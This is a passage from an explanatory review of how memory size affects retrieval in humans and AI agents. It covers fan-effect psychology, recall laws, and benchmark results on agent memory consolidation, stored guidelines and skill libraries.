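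That saving depends on finding the right rules, and language models often don't. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave 19 puzzles to GPT-5.4, which could already solve them all without memory. The puzzles came from ARC-AGI, a test in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids. The model then wrote lessons from the correct solutions and revised those lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of the puzzles. When it instead drew its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

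Both cases used the same experience, so repeated rewriting caused the damage. The models merged lessons from different kinds of problem and dropped the conditions under which each lesson applied. When the puzzles were too similar, the lessons fitted those puzzles but failed on simple variations.

A single bad stored procedure can noticeably harm an agent's performance. In a simulated online shop, one procedure encouraged the agent to keep clicking "Next" when it should have clicked "Buy Now". Deleting that procedure raised the agent's success rate.

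Zhang and colleagues also restricted how GPT-5.4 could update its memory to see which step did the most damage. The table gives its accuracy on a longer stream of ARC-AGI puzzles after 400 steps:

| How the agent updated its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Added new lessons only | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons, without rewriting | 64.0% |
| Added new lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
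| Kept the original solutions, with no lessons | 76.6% |

Allowing deletion raised accuracy by 14 points compared with only adding lessons. Hiding the old lessons helped even more, presumably because it stopped their mistakes from affecting new ones. But every form of consolidation did worse than keeping the original solutions.

More recent models had the same problem when they controlled their own memory. GPT-5.5 rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68% by step 400. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without memory to 58%, then fell to 48%, which was still above its score without memory. Stronger models have appeared since.

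Keeping everything is not a permanent solution either. The researchers acknowledge that original records grow without limit and that an agent eventually needs general lessons to transfer what it has learned. They recommend keeping the originals as evidence and consolidating them selectively, instead of after every task.

### Forgetting without losing rare details

*Let Them Sleep* (2026) argues that agents should delete their original records after extracting the lessons from them. In its experiments, a simple conversational agent had accumulated 675 entries but retrieved only five at a time. Agents with such stores also retrieved failed approaches that looked relevant and retried them.

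The first figure is a weak reason to delete anything, since an entry that the agent doesn't retrieve does little harm. The repeated failures are a better reason, but an agent that deletes its record of a failure may also repeat that failure, unless it has kept a lesson about why the approach failed.

Frequency of use is also a poor guide to which memories an agent can safely delete. Anderson and Schooler give the value of considering a memory as pG, where p is the probability of needing it and G is the gain from having it. A rule that deletes rarely used memories accounts only for p. The cook may need to remember her friend's nut allergy only once a year, but forgetting it could be disastrous.

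Archiving avoids much of this risk. The agent can remove an old record from its main index, so that the record no longer crowds everyday searches, and keep a copy to consult when a summary seems doubtful or a search fails. These copies need little storage. Omri and colleagues found that a plain embedding store for a million-token history took up about 7 megabytes. It is still hard for the agent to know when to look in the archive, because if it has forgotten about the allergy, it has no reason to check.

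When a user asks the agent to delete something private, the agent has to remove the original record and any summary or lesson that still reveals the information, not just archive them. This is much easier if the agent has kept links between them.

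## How human memory copes with more knowledge

People cannot delete memories at will, yet they keep learning for decades. Psychologists have measured how much each additional fact slows or blocks the recall of others. The size of the effect depends on how the facts are related and on the cue that prompts recall.

### The fan effect

In 1974 the psychologist John Anderson, who later worked with Schooler on the costs of memory, had participants memorise 26 sentences that each put a person in a place, such as "A hippie is in the park." Some people and places appeared in one sentence, others in two or three. Participants then judged, as quickly as they could, whether they had studied each test sentence. The false sentences recombined people and places from the list, so recognising the words was not enough. Average response times rose with the number of sentences that shared each concept:

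| Sentences about the person, and about the place | Studied sentence | New combination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 seconds | 1.20 seconds |
| 2 | 1.20 seconds | 1.36 seconds |
| 3 | 1.36 seconds | 1.47 seconds |

People tend to take longer to confirm a fact about a concept when they have learned more facts about it. Psychologists call this the fan effect, where a concept's fan is the number of facts linked to it. The effect also occurs with knowledge people had before an experiment. *Experience Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Reder, Paynter and colleagues, 2007) describes experiments in which participants learned new facts, some of them invented, about famous people such as Napoleon. The more they learned about a person, the longer they took to confirm true facts they already knew.

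Anderson (1983) explained the effect by spreading activation. Reading "hippie" activates that concept, and the activation spreads along links to the facts connected with it. More links leave less activation for each fact, and a less active fact takes longer to retrieve. A later version of the theory gives the activation A of a fact that links two concepts as

A = B + W(S - ln f₁) + W(S - ln f₂),

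and its retrieval time as F × e^(-A). B depends on how often and how recently the person has used the fact, f₁ and f₂ are the fans of the two concepts, and W is the share of attention each concept gets. S sets the strength of a link when the fan is 1, and F converts activation into time.

W is usually set to one third, which makes retrieval time grow as the cube root of f₁ × f₂. This roughly fits Anderson's averages if retrieval takes 0.23 seconds when both fans are 1, and reading the sentence and pressing a key take another 0.88 seconds. The formula then gives a total of 1.25 seconds when both fans are 2, compared with the 1.20 seconds he measured.

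The logarithmic slowdown also matches the uncertainty a cue leaves about which fact is needed. If a concept has f facts and each is equally likely to be needed, the chance for any one fact is 1/f, and the logarithm of that chance is -ln f. A more specific cue would reduce the uncertainty and therefore the slowdown.

### Why experts are not lost in thought

Taken literally, the formula implies that someone who knew a thousand facts about each of two concepts would need about 24 seconds to recognise a fact linking them. In 1978 Edward Smith, Nancy Adams and Dennis Schorr pointed out the paradox that experts would be very slow to retrieve what they know if the fan effect were universal.

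An experiment by Smith and colleagues suggested that learning more facts about a person does not always slow retrieval. Participants learned facts that belonged to one theme, such as Marty breaking the bottle at the christening of a ship. Learning more facts about Marty did not slow them down, as long as the facts fitted the theme. The researchers concluded that people store related facts as an organised whole.

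Lynne Reder suspected that the participants had avoided the search. Someone who knows that Marty was at a ship christening can accept "Marty broke the bottle" because it sounds right. Smith and colleagues tested this idea by adding a new word to some test sentences, as in "Marty broke the champagne bottle", and the fan effect did not return. Reder replied that participants could identify the false sentences by the unfamiliar word.

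In 1980 Reder and Anderson varied the false sentences more carefully. The fan effect disappeared when these sentences had nothing to do with the theme, but came back when they fitted it, because participants then had to remember exactly what they had studied. In 1983 Reder and Brian Ross asked some participants to judge only whether a sentence was consistent with what they had learned, and these participants got faster as they learned more relevant facts.

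Experts often judge whether a statement is plausible instead of searching for an exact fact. Reder and colleagues consider the paradox solved for this reason, but it explains only some of what experts do. A cook who knows thirty things about her grandmother's lemon cake can tell at once that it contains flour, but she has to remember whether it bakes at 170°C or 180°C, because both are plausible.

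Practice can make up for some of the difference. In the formula's usual version, a fact used twice as often, at similar times in the past, takes half as long to retrieve, which would offset an eightfold increase in the fan of one concept. Barbara Hayes-Roth reported in 1977 that very well-learned material seemed immune to the fan effect.

Integration can also help when people need the exact fact. In 1991 Gabriel Radvansky and Rose Zacks had participants learn sentences that put objects in places. Learning that several objects were in one place slowed retrieval little or not at all, apparently because participants pictured a single scene. Learning that one object was in several places did slow retrieval, since no single scene could contain all the places. The slowdown therefore depends on how many separate memories compete, and that number can grow much more slowly than the number of facts.

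### Chunks and retrieval structures

Experts combine facts into larger units that psychologists call chunks. In a 1973 study, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions for five seconds to a master, a good club player and a beginner. The master correctly replaced about 16 pieces from memory when shown mid-game positions from real games, while the club player replaced about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the others.

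The chess master evidently recognised familiar groups of pieces and remembered each group as a unit. Simon and Chase estimated that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 such patterns. The master has to find the right ones within seconds, which would be impossible by checking them one at a time at any ordinary human speed.

Chunks reduce the number of items to remember but don't explain how an expert finds them later. In 1995 Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed that experts build retrieval structures, which are organised sets of cues learned in advance. Their best-known example is a student who practised remembering random digits for more than 230 hours. The number he could recall rose from 7 to 79, but his memory for letters stayed at about six. He was a runner, so he coded groups of three or four digits as race times, then combined these groups into larger ones. To recall the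 digits, he started with the largest groups and worked down to the smaller ones.

Organisation can help without so much practice. *Hierarchical Retrieval Schemes in Recall of Categorized Word Lists* (Bower, Clark and colleagues, 1969) compared recall of words presented in a hierarchy of categories with recall of words presented in random order. Participants recalled two to three times as many words from the hierarchy. The advantage was smaller when they only had to recognise the words, so the hierarchy seems to have helped mainly with finding the words in memory.

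A retrieval structure works like an index, because each cue leads to only a few items. If someone links a thousand facts directly to one concept, retrieval takes 10 × 0.23 = 2.3 seconds by the cube-root rule. If they arrange the facts in three levels, with ten branches at each node, retrieval takes three quicker steps that total about 1.5 seconds. For a million facts, retrieval takes 23 seconds without levels and about 3 seconds with six levels. The hierarchy's retrieval time grows as log N, but people have to build a new structure for each kind of material, as the student's memory for letters shows.

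### Checking whether anything in memory matches

Jeremy Wolfe's 2012 paper, *Saved by a Log*, measured how long people take to compare what they see with a memorised set. Participants learned pictures of 1 to 100 objects, then looked for any of them in displays of 1 to 16 objects. The task is similar to looking for any of several suitcases on a baggage carousel.

Response times grew in proportion to the number of objects on display but only with the logarithm of the number in memory. Increasing the memorised set from 50 objects to 100 therefore added about as much time as increasing it from one to two. Results for memorised sets of up to 16 objects accurately predicted the times of other participants who had memorised 100. Later experiments found a similar pattern with up to 500 objects, although people traded some accuracy for speed with the largest sets.

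Wolfe gives the example of looking for any of 1,000 friends in a crowd of 100. At 25 milliseconds per comparison, checking every face against every friend would take more than 40 minutes. If search time grows logarithmically with the number of friends, the search takes seconds.

One explanation is that the brain gathers evidence for a match with every memorised object at once, and responds when the evidence for one of them reaches a threshold. More objects mean more chances of a false match, so the threshold has to rise to keep the overall error rate the same. If one more unit of evidence makes a false match with any given object ten times less likely, a set ten times larger needs a threshold only one unit higher. The score of the best irrelevant match in an embedding search also rises slowly as the store grows. In one test in *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall* (2026), it averaged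 about 1.5 standard deviations with 8 memories and about 4.2 with 2,048.

People are worse at searching only the relevant part of memory. In one follow-up, participants memorised two groups of eight objects, with each group paired with a background scene. The background showed them which group to look for. They rarely chose an object from the wrong group, but they were about as slow as when they searched for any of the 16 objects. The extra time disappeared only when they looked for the same group many times in a row.

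The evidence for the logarithmic relationship comes mostly from studies run under favourable conditions. Barbosa, Ruarte and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the effects of context, visual working memory, and inhibitory control*, note that most such studies use well-memorised objects on blank backgrounds. Participants in the follow-up, for instance, had to score at least 90% on memory tests before the search began.

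### Recalling items without a cue

Recall is much harder when nothing in view matches the memory. In free recall, participants see a list of random words and then write down as many as they can, in any order. The neuroscientist Misha Tsodyks and colleagues developed a model in which each word that comes to mind leads to the next. *Fundamental Law of Memory Recall* (Naim, Katkov and colleagues, 2019) explains that each word leads to the stored word most similar to it, or to the second most similar if the most similar was the word recalled just before it. Eventually the process enters a loop and produces no new words.

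The number of words recalled before the loop can be worked out in three steps:

1. Suppose first that every jump is equally likely to land on any of the M stored words. The problem is then like asking people's birthdays until one repeats, which happens after about 24 people because √(π × 365/2) ≈ 24. For M words, the average is √(πM/2).
2. Similarity works in both directions, however: if "lemon" is similar to "cake", then "cake" is equally similar to "lemon". This halves the chance of jumping back to any particular earlier word.
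3. A third of the jumps back lead onto a new route instead of into a loop. Together with the halving, this cuts the chance of getting stuck at each step to a third, which has the same effect as tripling M.

The number recalled is therefore

R = √(3πM/2) ≈ 2.17√M.

| Words retained | Words recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8.7 | 54% |
| 64 | 17 | 27% |
| 256 | 35 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 217 | 2% |

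To test the formula, Naim and colleagues needed to know how many words from a list participants had retained. They used lists of 8 to 512 words, showing each word for 1 or 1.5 seconds. After one list, participants recalled as many words as they could. After another list of the same length, they saw one word from it beside a new word and tried to pick the one from the list. If 80% of participants choose correctly, about 60% remember the word, because half of the other 40% guess right. For a list of 100 words, that means participants retained about 60, and the formula predicts that they will recall about 17.

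The results closely matched the formula at both speeds, although the researchers had not fitted any part of it to the data. Lists of simple facts, such as "Italians eat pizza", gave similar results with slightly lower recall. The last row of the table is an extrapolation far beyond the longest list.

Free recall and Wolfe's search differ mainly in the cue. In Wolfe's task, the object on the screen is the cue, and participants only have to decide whether it matches something in memory. In free recall, each memory has to serve as the cue for the next. For example, a cook may quickly recognise any of her 500 recipes but be unable to list more than 50 of them. The measures also differ, since Wolfe timed responses that were mostly correct, whereas Naim and colleagues counted the words participants recalled.

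Retrieving items can interfere with recognition even when the number of items stored does not. In *Overcoming the Negative Consequences of Interference From Recognition Memory Testing*, Malmberg, Criss and colleagues (2021) describe the puzzling result that, under some conditions, studying more words does not harm memory for them but testing more of them does. This is why Naim and colleagues gave each participant only one recognition test.

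### How meaning changes the growth rate

Random lists give people few cues for getting from one item to the next. *Large-scale study of human memory for meaningful narratives* (Georgiou, Can and colleagues, 2023) tested recall of eight stories of 18 to 130 clauses, with about 200 participants per story. The number of clauses recalled grew roughly in proportion to the number retained, not as its square root, as with random lists. Participants mostly retold events in order, which kept them from returning to clauses they had already recalled.

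When the researchers scrambled the clauses, recall fell sharply but recognition hardly changed. Participants had apparently stored as much as before but could retrieve less of it. Their recall was even lower than the formula predicts for random words, perhaps because they left out clauses that they couldn't fit into a story.

The linear growth in recall depends on how the researchers scored summaries. For the longest story, participants often condensed several clauses into one, and the researchers counted all of those clauses as recalled. Counting only the clauses participants produced makes the growth slower than linear.

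*Random Tree Model of Meaningful Memory* (Zhong, Can and colleagues, 2024) explains why the length of a retelling is limited. In its model, a reader stores a story as a tree, with the whole plot at the top, up to four main points below it, up to four details under each, and so on. During recall, the reader goes down only to the fourth level, counting the top as the first, because working memory, what a person can keep in mind at once, holds about four items. A retelling therefore contains at most 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 clauses.

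The model limits a retelling to 64 clauses, so a reader who had stored a thousand clauses in such a tree would have to cover about 16 of them with each clause of the retelling. The model matched average recall for 11 stories, but the longest had only 194 clauses, which was too short to test the limit. If the limit is real, people can still convey the gist of a very long story, but they mention a smaller share of the details they stored as stories get longer.

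### Whether knowledge slows older people

Older adults are slower on many memory tests. *The myth of cognitive decline* (Ramscar et al., 2014) attributes this to their greater knowledge, which gives them more to search. In the paper's simulations, computer learning models trained on more experience reproduced many of the changes seen in older adults.

The researchers also reinterpreted tests in which people learn pairs of words. Older adults have particular trouble with unrelated pairs. According to the University of Tübingen's *Forget about forgetting*, this is because they know better which words don't belong together, so they have more to overcome. In another text from the university, the researchers clarified that they weren't claiming that decline never happens, only that such tests aren't evidence of it.

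Critics objected that ageing also affects the brain itself. Psychologist Denise Park told National Geographic (2014) that scans show shrinkage even in healthy older brains. Bownds (2014) accepted in *The myth of cognitive decline with aging?* that the argument was relevant to tasks such as recalling words, but not to declines in attention and processing speed.

In *Age-Related Increases in Verbal Knowledge Are Not Associated With Word Finding Problems*, Shafto, James and colleagues (2016) tested whether knowledge interferes with finding words. If it does, people with larger vocabularies should have more trouble than others of the same age. They counted how often 708 adults aged 18 to 88 felt that a word was on the tip of their tongue. This happened more often to older people, as expected, but also to people with lower vocabulary scores. *Higher physical fitness levels are associated with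 less language decline* also found that people with larger vocabularies had fewer such failures, whether they were young or old.

*Paper-Based Assessment of the Effects of Aging on Response Time*, a small study, also found that people with better vocabularies recognised words more efficiently, with a correlation of 0.49 after allowing for age. These comparisons don't fully refute Ramscar's account, because people who learn many words may have had better memories to begin with, and that advantage could hide a small slowdown from knowing more.

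Vocabulary also probably grows too little in adulthood to account for much slowing. Marc Brysbaert and colleagues estimated in 2016 that an average American knows about 42,000 words at age 20 and 48,000 at 60. Over those years, search time would rise by 14% if it grew in proportion to vocabulary, 5% if it grew as the cube root, and only about 1% if it grew as the logarithm. But Ramscar's models also include knowledge of how words go together, which may grow faster than the number of words.

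### What carries over to other agents

The fan effect probably has counterparts in any agent that searches with ambiguous cues. If a cue fits a hundred stored facts equally well, the agent needs more information to choose among them. The amount needed grows with the logarithm of the number of matching facts, and the dilution of a language model's attention follows a similar rule.

Some benefits of organising knowledge don't depend on neurons. A program can use a hierarchy of cues much as the digit student did, and can build one without hundreds of hours of practice. An AI agent that merges facts into larger units loses detail, as a person does when retelling a long story, but the agent can keep the original text.

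The square-root law is much less general because it depends on a search with no record of where it has been. An ordinary database can list everything it contains. Agents can still fall into similar loops when they base each search on the results of the last one, as did the search agent in the study by Zhao and colleagues, which kept finding the same documents. An agent can avoid some of this repetition by excluding documents it has already seen.

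Human biology imposes other limits, including the capacity of working memory, the effects of ageing and the signal delay in large brains. A person can work with about four items at a time, whereas engineers can enlarge a model's context or run more searches at once.

The laboratory stores were also tiny, with at most a few hundred items that participants had usually just learned. A person who knows 42,000 words would need more than 17 minutes to check them one by one at 25 milliseconds each. People normally recognise a word in under a second, so they cannot be retrieving well-practised knowledge by slowly scanning everything they know. The speed of everyday recognition is much weaker evidence about how people retrieve knowledge that they rarely use, or that nothing in the situation brings to mind.

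## Whether more capable AI agents handle larger memories better

Researchers can give an AI agent a better language model and test it again with the same memory store, whereas psychologists cannot run a comparable experiment on people. This lets researchers see whether a more capable agent copes better as its store grows, or whether the larger store cancels the better model's gains.

### What the comparison has to vary

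A study of this question has to vary the model and the size of the memory store separately, while keeping the facts each task needs in the store unchanged.

Suppose an apprentice and a head chef each look for the same 100 recipes, first in a folder with few other recipes and then in one with thousands of others. The apprentice finds 80 in the small folder and 60 in the large one, while the chef finds 90 and then 80. The larger folder makes the apprentice miss 20 more recipes and the chef only 10 more, but it doubles the number each of them misses, from 20 to 40 and from 10 to 20. Measured by that ratio, the chef is more accurate with both folders but handles the increase in size no better than the apprentice.

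### Adding 400 irrelevant conversations

*When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* (Shao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this design. The study used LongMemEval, a test with questions about a user's past conversations with an assistant. Each agent first had only the conversations that contained the answer, about 4,200 tokens on average. The researchers then added up to 400 other complete conversations, which brought the store to about a million tokens. A user who had one conversation a day would take 13 months to accumulate 400.

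They repeated this with six memory systems and three Qwen3 models, which have 8 billion, 32 billion and 235 billion parameters. An answer counted only if it was correct and the agent had searched its memory no more than twice. The researchers applied this limit afterwards, so the agents were free to search more often.

The table gives the percentage of answers that counted, first with no added conversations and then with 400. The last four rows follow from the failure rates Shao and colleagues report.

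| Memory system | 8 billion | 32 billion | 235 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG | 78.2 → 58.2 | 82.6 → 63.5 | 84.8 → 68.8 |
| LiCoMemory | 53.5 → 52.2 | 78.6 → 78.5 | 81.4 → 80.1 |
| OpenClaw | 58.0 → 45.5 | 63.5 → 58.0 | 74.0 → 69.5 |
| MemOS-Tree | 41.0 → 1.6 | 42.0 → 2.4 | 68.4 → 26.6 |
| Mem0 | 43.6 → 13.0 | 37.6 → 7.0 | 23.2 → 16.8 |
| MemOS-text | 51.6 → 2.4 | 41.6 → 2.8 | 39.0 → 14.2 |

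HippoRAG searches a network of linked facts and returns a fixed number of passages, and agents nearly always used it once per question. With it, the three models lost 20.0, 19.1 and 16.0 points as the store grew. Each score has a 95% margin of error of about 2 points, so the difference between the largest and smallest losses is close to what chance could produce. Errors roughly doubled in all three models. The largest model has 29 times as many parameters as the smallest, but with the full store, which included 400 irrelevant conversations, it scored lower than the smallest model did with only the evidence.

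With LiCoMemory, which lets the agent search in several steps, results depended heavily on model size and hardly at all on store size. With the full store, the smallest model went over the retrieval budget on 38.6% of questions, the middle one on 15.7% and the largest on 2.0%.

The larger models were better at stopping once they had enough information, whatever the size of the store. The rates were already 37.2%, 15.4% and 1.9% before the researchers added anything to it, so the figures above don't show that larger models cope better with larger stores. If five searches are allowed, the smallest model's score with the full store rises from 52.2% to 63.1%, so a good part of its deficit came from searching too much.

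Mem0 is a counterexample. With the full store, the largest model went over budget on 79.2% of questions, up from 46.0% when the store held only the evidence. The smallest model rarely went over budget with the full store, but it stopped with a wrong answer 85.6% of the time. With only the evidence, the smallest model scored highest of the three because the other two kept searching.

Extra searching sometimes helps. With MemOS-Tree, allowing six searches instead of two raised the largest model's score from 26.6% to 37.8%, while the two smaller models barely improved.

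Across all six memory systems, the largest model scored highest once the store was full, which is the study's best evidence that capability still helps in a large store. However, the choice of memory system mattered more than the choice of model. The same 235-billion-parameter model scored from 14.2% to 80.1%, depending on the system.

The size of the loss also depends on the test. On LoCoMo, another set of questions about long conversations, the same 400 additions lowered scores with HippoRAG and LiCoMemory by only 0.7 to 3.2 points. The margins of error were about 6 points in most cases, so the study can't show whether larger models lost less.

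All the models in the table belong to one family and are far less capable than today's best models. The added conversations were also only irrelevant, whereas memory stores that grow naturally contain plenty of outdated and contradictory information. Newer models lost less performance on some long-context tests too, but those tests gave the model all the text directly, so it had no memory system to operate.

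### How many guidelines a model can use

Agents also store advice for themselves, but a model may be able to find all of it and not be able to use it. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built by a team at IBM. After an agent completed each training task, its underlying model wrote one to three short lessons. The model then merged lessons with the same meaning into guidelines.

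The test was AppWorld, in which an agent writes programs to operate nine simulated applications, such as email and payments. DeepSeek-V3.2 was already fairly good at it, and gpt-oss-120b was not. The table shows how many of 168 test tasks each completed with different numbers of its own guidelines in the context:

| Model | Guidelines | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 79.8% |
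| | 12 | 82.7% |
| | 19 | 83.9% |
| | 47 | 85.7% |
| | 191 | 89.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 39.9% |
| | 24 | 53.6% |
| | about 29, chosen partly to suit the task | 55.4% |
| | 199 | 51.2% |

The researchers conclude that the right amount of memory depends on the model, because the stronger model kept improving with more memory while the weaker one did better with a selection of it.

The first half of that conclusion is fairly secure. When the team reran identical DeepSeek configurations, about 32 of the 168 tasks switched between pass and fail, but most of the changes cancelled out. The team treats differences of less than about five tasks as noise, and DeepSeek passed 16 more tasks with 191 guidelines than with none.

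The evidence for the second half is weaker. The selected set beat the full set by seven tasks, which is only a little above the noise, and the fixed set of 24 beat the full set by four, which is within the noise. The team also tried four configurations on the test tasks themselves and reported the best, which favours a lucky result. Even with the full set, gpt-oss-120b scored 11.3 points higher than with no memory, so these results don't show that knowledge made the weaker model worse overall. The clearest advantage of selection was that it used 116,000 tokens per task, compared with 166,000 for the full set.

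The other models' gains from guidelines don't consistently follow their ability. GLM-5 completed 87.5% of tasks with or without its 72 guidelines. Without guidelines, Gemma-4-31B scored between DeepSeek and gpt-oss-120b, but it gained only about a point from 87 guidelines. In a later test with a different agent program, GLM-5.3-Flash completed 87.8% of tasks with no guidelines, 88.4% with 29 and 93.2% with 164. The team ran each setting twice, and both runs with all 164 guidelines beat all the others.

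A bigger problem for this question is that each model wrote its own guidelines. The weaker model may have been worse at using 199 pieces of advice, or its advice may have been worse. One guideline, which the system had derived many times, was to keep fetching pages of results until a page had fewer entries than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20 when the real default was 5, so it stopped after the first page. Swapping the two models' guidelines would separate skill at writing advice from skill at using it, but the team did not report such a test.

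The sets differed in content as well as size. DeepSeek's set of 12 guidelines was a summary, while 144 of the guidelines in its set of 191 each came from a single lesson. The larger set may have helped because it kept rare details that the summary lost.

Wang, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Makes the Difference*, gave three older models between 0 and 100 pieces of past conversation retrieved from the same memory store. Accuracy generally rose and then fell as the number of pieces increased, and GPT-4o was the most robust of the three to long contexts.

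### A formula for choosing among skills

Many agents now have libraries of skills. A skill is a file of instructions for one kind of job, such as filling in a PDF form. To save space, the agent usually sees only each skill's name and a short description, and opens the full file if it decides the skill is relevant. Public collections have grown quickly. One grew from 2,179 skills to 40,285 in 20 days at the start of 2026.

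Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, proposed a formula for how often a model picks the right skill from a list of N:

accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ) − εI.

Here α is the accuracy with a short list, κ is the list length at which the first term falls to half of α, and γ sets how steeply it falls. I measures how much the skills resemble each other, and ε measures how much that resemblance lowers accuracy. Li based the second term partly on the fan effect in human memory.

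Li tested GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on made-up skills and fitted the first term to the results. The fitted κ was 91.8 for GPT-4o-mini and 83.5 for GPT-4o, so the stronger model appeared to have slightly less capacity. Li suggests this could be a quirk of the fitting, or that capacity is partly independent of general ability.

The way Li built the library offers another explanation. It drew on 40 categories of skill with five variants in each. Suppose a model always found the right category and then guessed among whichever variants were on the list. Its accuracy would follow nearly the same curve:

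| Skills on the list | Fitted formula, GPT-4o-mini | Right category, then a guess |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 83% |
| 50 | 72% | 61% |
| 100 | 45% | 39% |
| 200 | 20% | 20% |

If that is roughly what the models did, κ reflects how many near-duplicates were in the library and has little to do with either model's capacity. Li's other results fit this reading. Both models chose perfectly from 20 clearly distinct skills. When the list had ten skills with two lookalikes each, GPT-4o was right 70% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 37%, so greater capability did help in telling similar skills apart.

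Li also had the models choose a group of similar skills first and then a skill within it. With lists of 60 to 120 skills, this raised GPT-4o-mini's score from about 45% to about 84%, and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%. The weaker model overtook the stronger one, which is odd enough to be a reason for some caution about the exact figures.

### Recognising a skill and failing to use it

The fitted formula, extended to 1,000 skills, predicts an accuracy below 2%. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) found far better results with newer models. It gave GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 a task, the skills it needed and 1,000 irrelevant skills. When the models only had to choose skills, they picked 73.9% of the needed ones. Besides using newer models, this test had a library less crowded with similar skills and let a model pick up to five. Still, a fixed capacity of about 90 skills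 is clearly not a general law.

The same models did much worse when they had to choose skills while doing the task. Across 82 tasks, they opened 73.6% of the needed skills when the library had no irrelevant ones, but only 27.4% when it had 1,000. They rarely opened a wrong skill, but in about half of the runs with the larger library they opened none.

With no irrelevant skills, the models could pick out 98.4% of the skills they needed. Adding 1,000 irrelevant skills lowered that share by about 25 points and widened the gap between what the models could pick out and what they opened from about 25 points to 47.

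To find the cause, Liu and colleagues took ten of the tasks and replaced the text about each irrelevant skill with a meaningless placeholder of about the same length. The share of needed skills that the models opened rose from 18.6% to 63.9%, close to the 73.5% they opened with no extra skills. The length of the list was therefore not the main problem. Telling the models to think about skills before starting raised the share less, to 44.6%, and some then planned to use a skill but never opened it.

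The researchers also tested three stronger models on 37 tasks. The table shows how the results changed when the number of irrelevant skills rose from zero to 1,000. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Needed skills opened | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.3% → 30.9% | 64.9% → 62.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% → 43.0% | 59.5% → 51.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.2% → 49.3% | 54.1% → 43.2% |

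Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks and had the largest drop in skills opened, but it lost the least from that drop, only one task out of 37. A capable model can often work out for itself the information a skill contains, in which case failing to retrieve the skill has little effect on its performance.

Most of the loss in the main test was also avoidable. Liu and colleagues added a separate step in which a language model wrote several search queries, an embedding search found candidates, and the language model chose up to five skills for the agent to see. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, the three original models then solved 52.8% of tasks, up from 38.6% without the extra step and about the same as with no irrelevant skills. With 10,000 irrelevant skills, they still solved 50.4%. The step cut total token use at 1,000 skills by almost three-quarters. But it picked only 72.2% of the needed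 skills from the largest library, and the agent could not recover the ones it left out.

### Differences between models and between agent programs

Even smaller libraries are enough to show a gap between strong and weak models. In *Skill-Use*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) placed one relevant skill in libraries of 1, 10, 20 and 30 skills. Most of the decline came between 1 and 10 skills, especially in the weaker models, and larger libraries made little further difference. As in Liu's study, models that failed usually didn't open any skill.

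In the main test, GPT-5.5 and two Claude Opus models opened the relevant skill at least 94% of the time when running in Claude Code, Anthropic's program for operating agents. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 each did so 32.4% of the time, but in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, their rates were 65.0% and 70.6%, respectively. An apparent gap in capability can therefore come largely from the program around the model.

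Some of the leaders' advantage may also come from opening skills more readily, which makes an agent miss fewer skills it needs but read more that it doesn't. Han and colleagues wrote 53 further tasks that resembled a skill's subject but didn't call for the skill. When some models opened a skill needlessly and others didn't, the ones that opened it were mostly GPT-5.5 and the Claude Opus models.

Estimates of how many irrelevant skills a model can tolerate vary widely. In *SkillCoach* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash's choices began to get worse at about 26 irrelevant skills, while another model's did not until about 194. *SkillBrowser* (2026) reports that, on questions about mathematical theorems, Qwen3.6-Plus opened the right skill 71.2% of the time with 4 descriptions in view and 7.1% with 512.

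### Searching thousands of skills and tools

Once a library is too large to list, a search program has to narrow it down before the model sees anything. *SkillGATE* (2026) measured how often several methods ranked the right skill first as a library grew from 1,000 skills to 26,262:

| Search method | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Similarity | 10.4 |
| Links between related skills | 15.6 |
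| Tree of categories | 37.9 |

The similarity search lost about 7 points for each tenfold increase, close to the decline other researchers measured for keyword search over company documents. The tree did worst because its errors compound. If a program chooses the right branch 90% of the time at each of five levels, it reaches the right skill only 59% of the time. Grouping helped in Li's test, which had only two levels and at most 120 skills. The method that lost least in *SkillGATE* used a tree to narrow the search and links between skills to recover from wrong branches.

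Training can improve searching without a larger model. *ToolSearcher* (2026) used one small model, with 4 billion parameters, to find tools, which are programs that an agent can call. It scored the results with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the right tools that were found with the share of the chosen tools that were right. When the collection grew from 4,000 tools to 8,000, the score for a single similarity search fell from 0.496 to 0.415, and the score for repeated searching by the untrained model fell from 0.573 to 0.520. A version trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful searches, fell from 0.690 to 0.643, the smallest loss as a fraction of the starting score. Training did not remove the effect of size, since all the methods scored lower still at 16,000 tools.

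A shortlist can also leave out something useful, and how much that matters depends on the model. *TRACER* (2026) tested four models with a collection of 128 tools. Three of them chose more accurately from a shortlist of five than from the full list, including GPT-5.4, which improved by 4.7 points. In a set of banking tasks, however, GPT-5.4 and Grok-4 scored 3.4 and 2.1 points higher with the full list than with the best shortlist, while the other two models did not need the full list.

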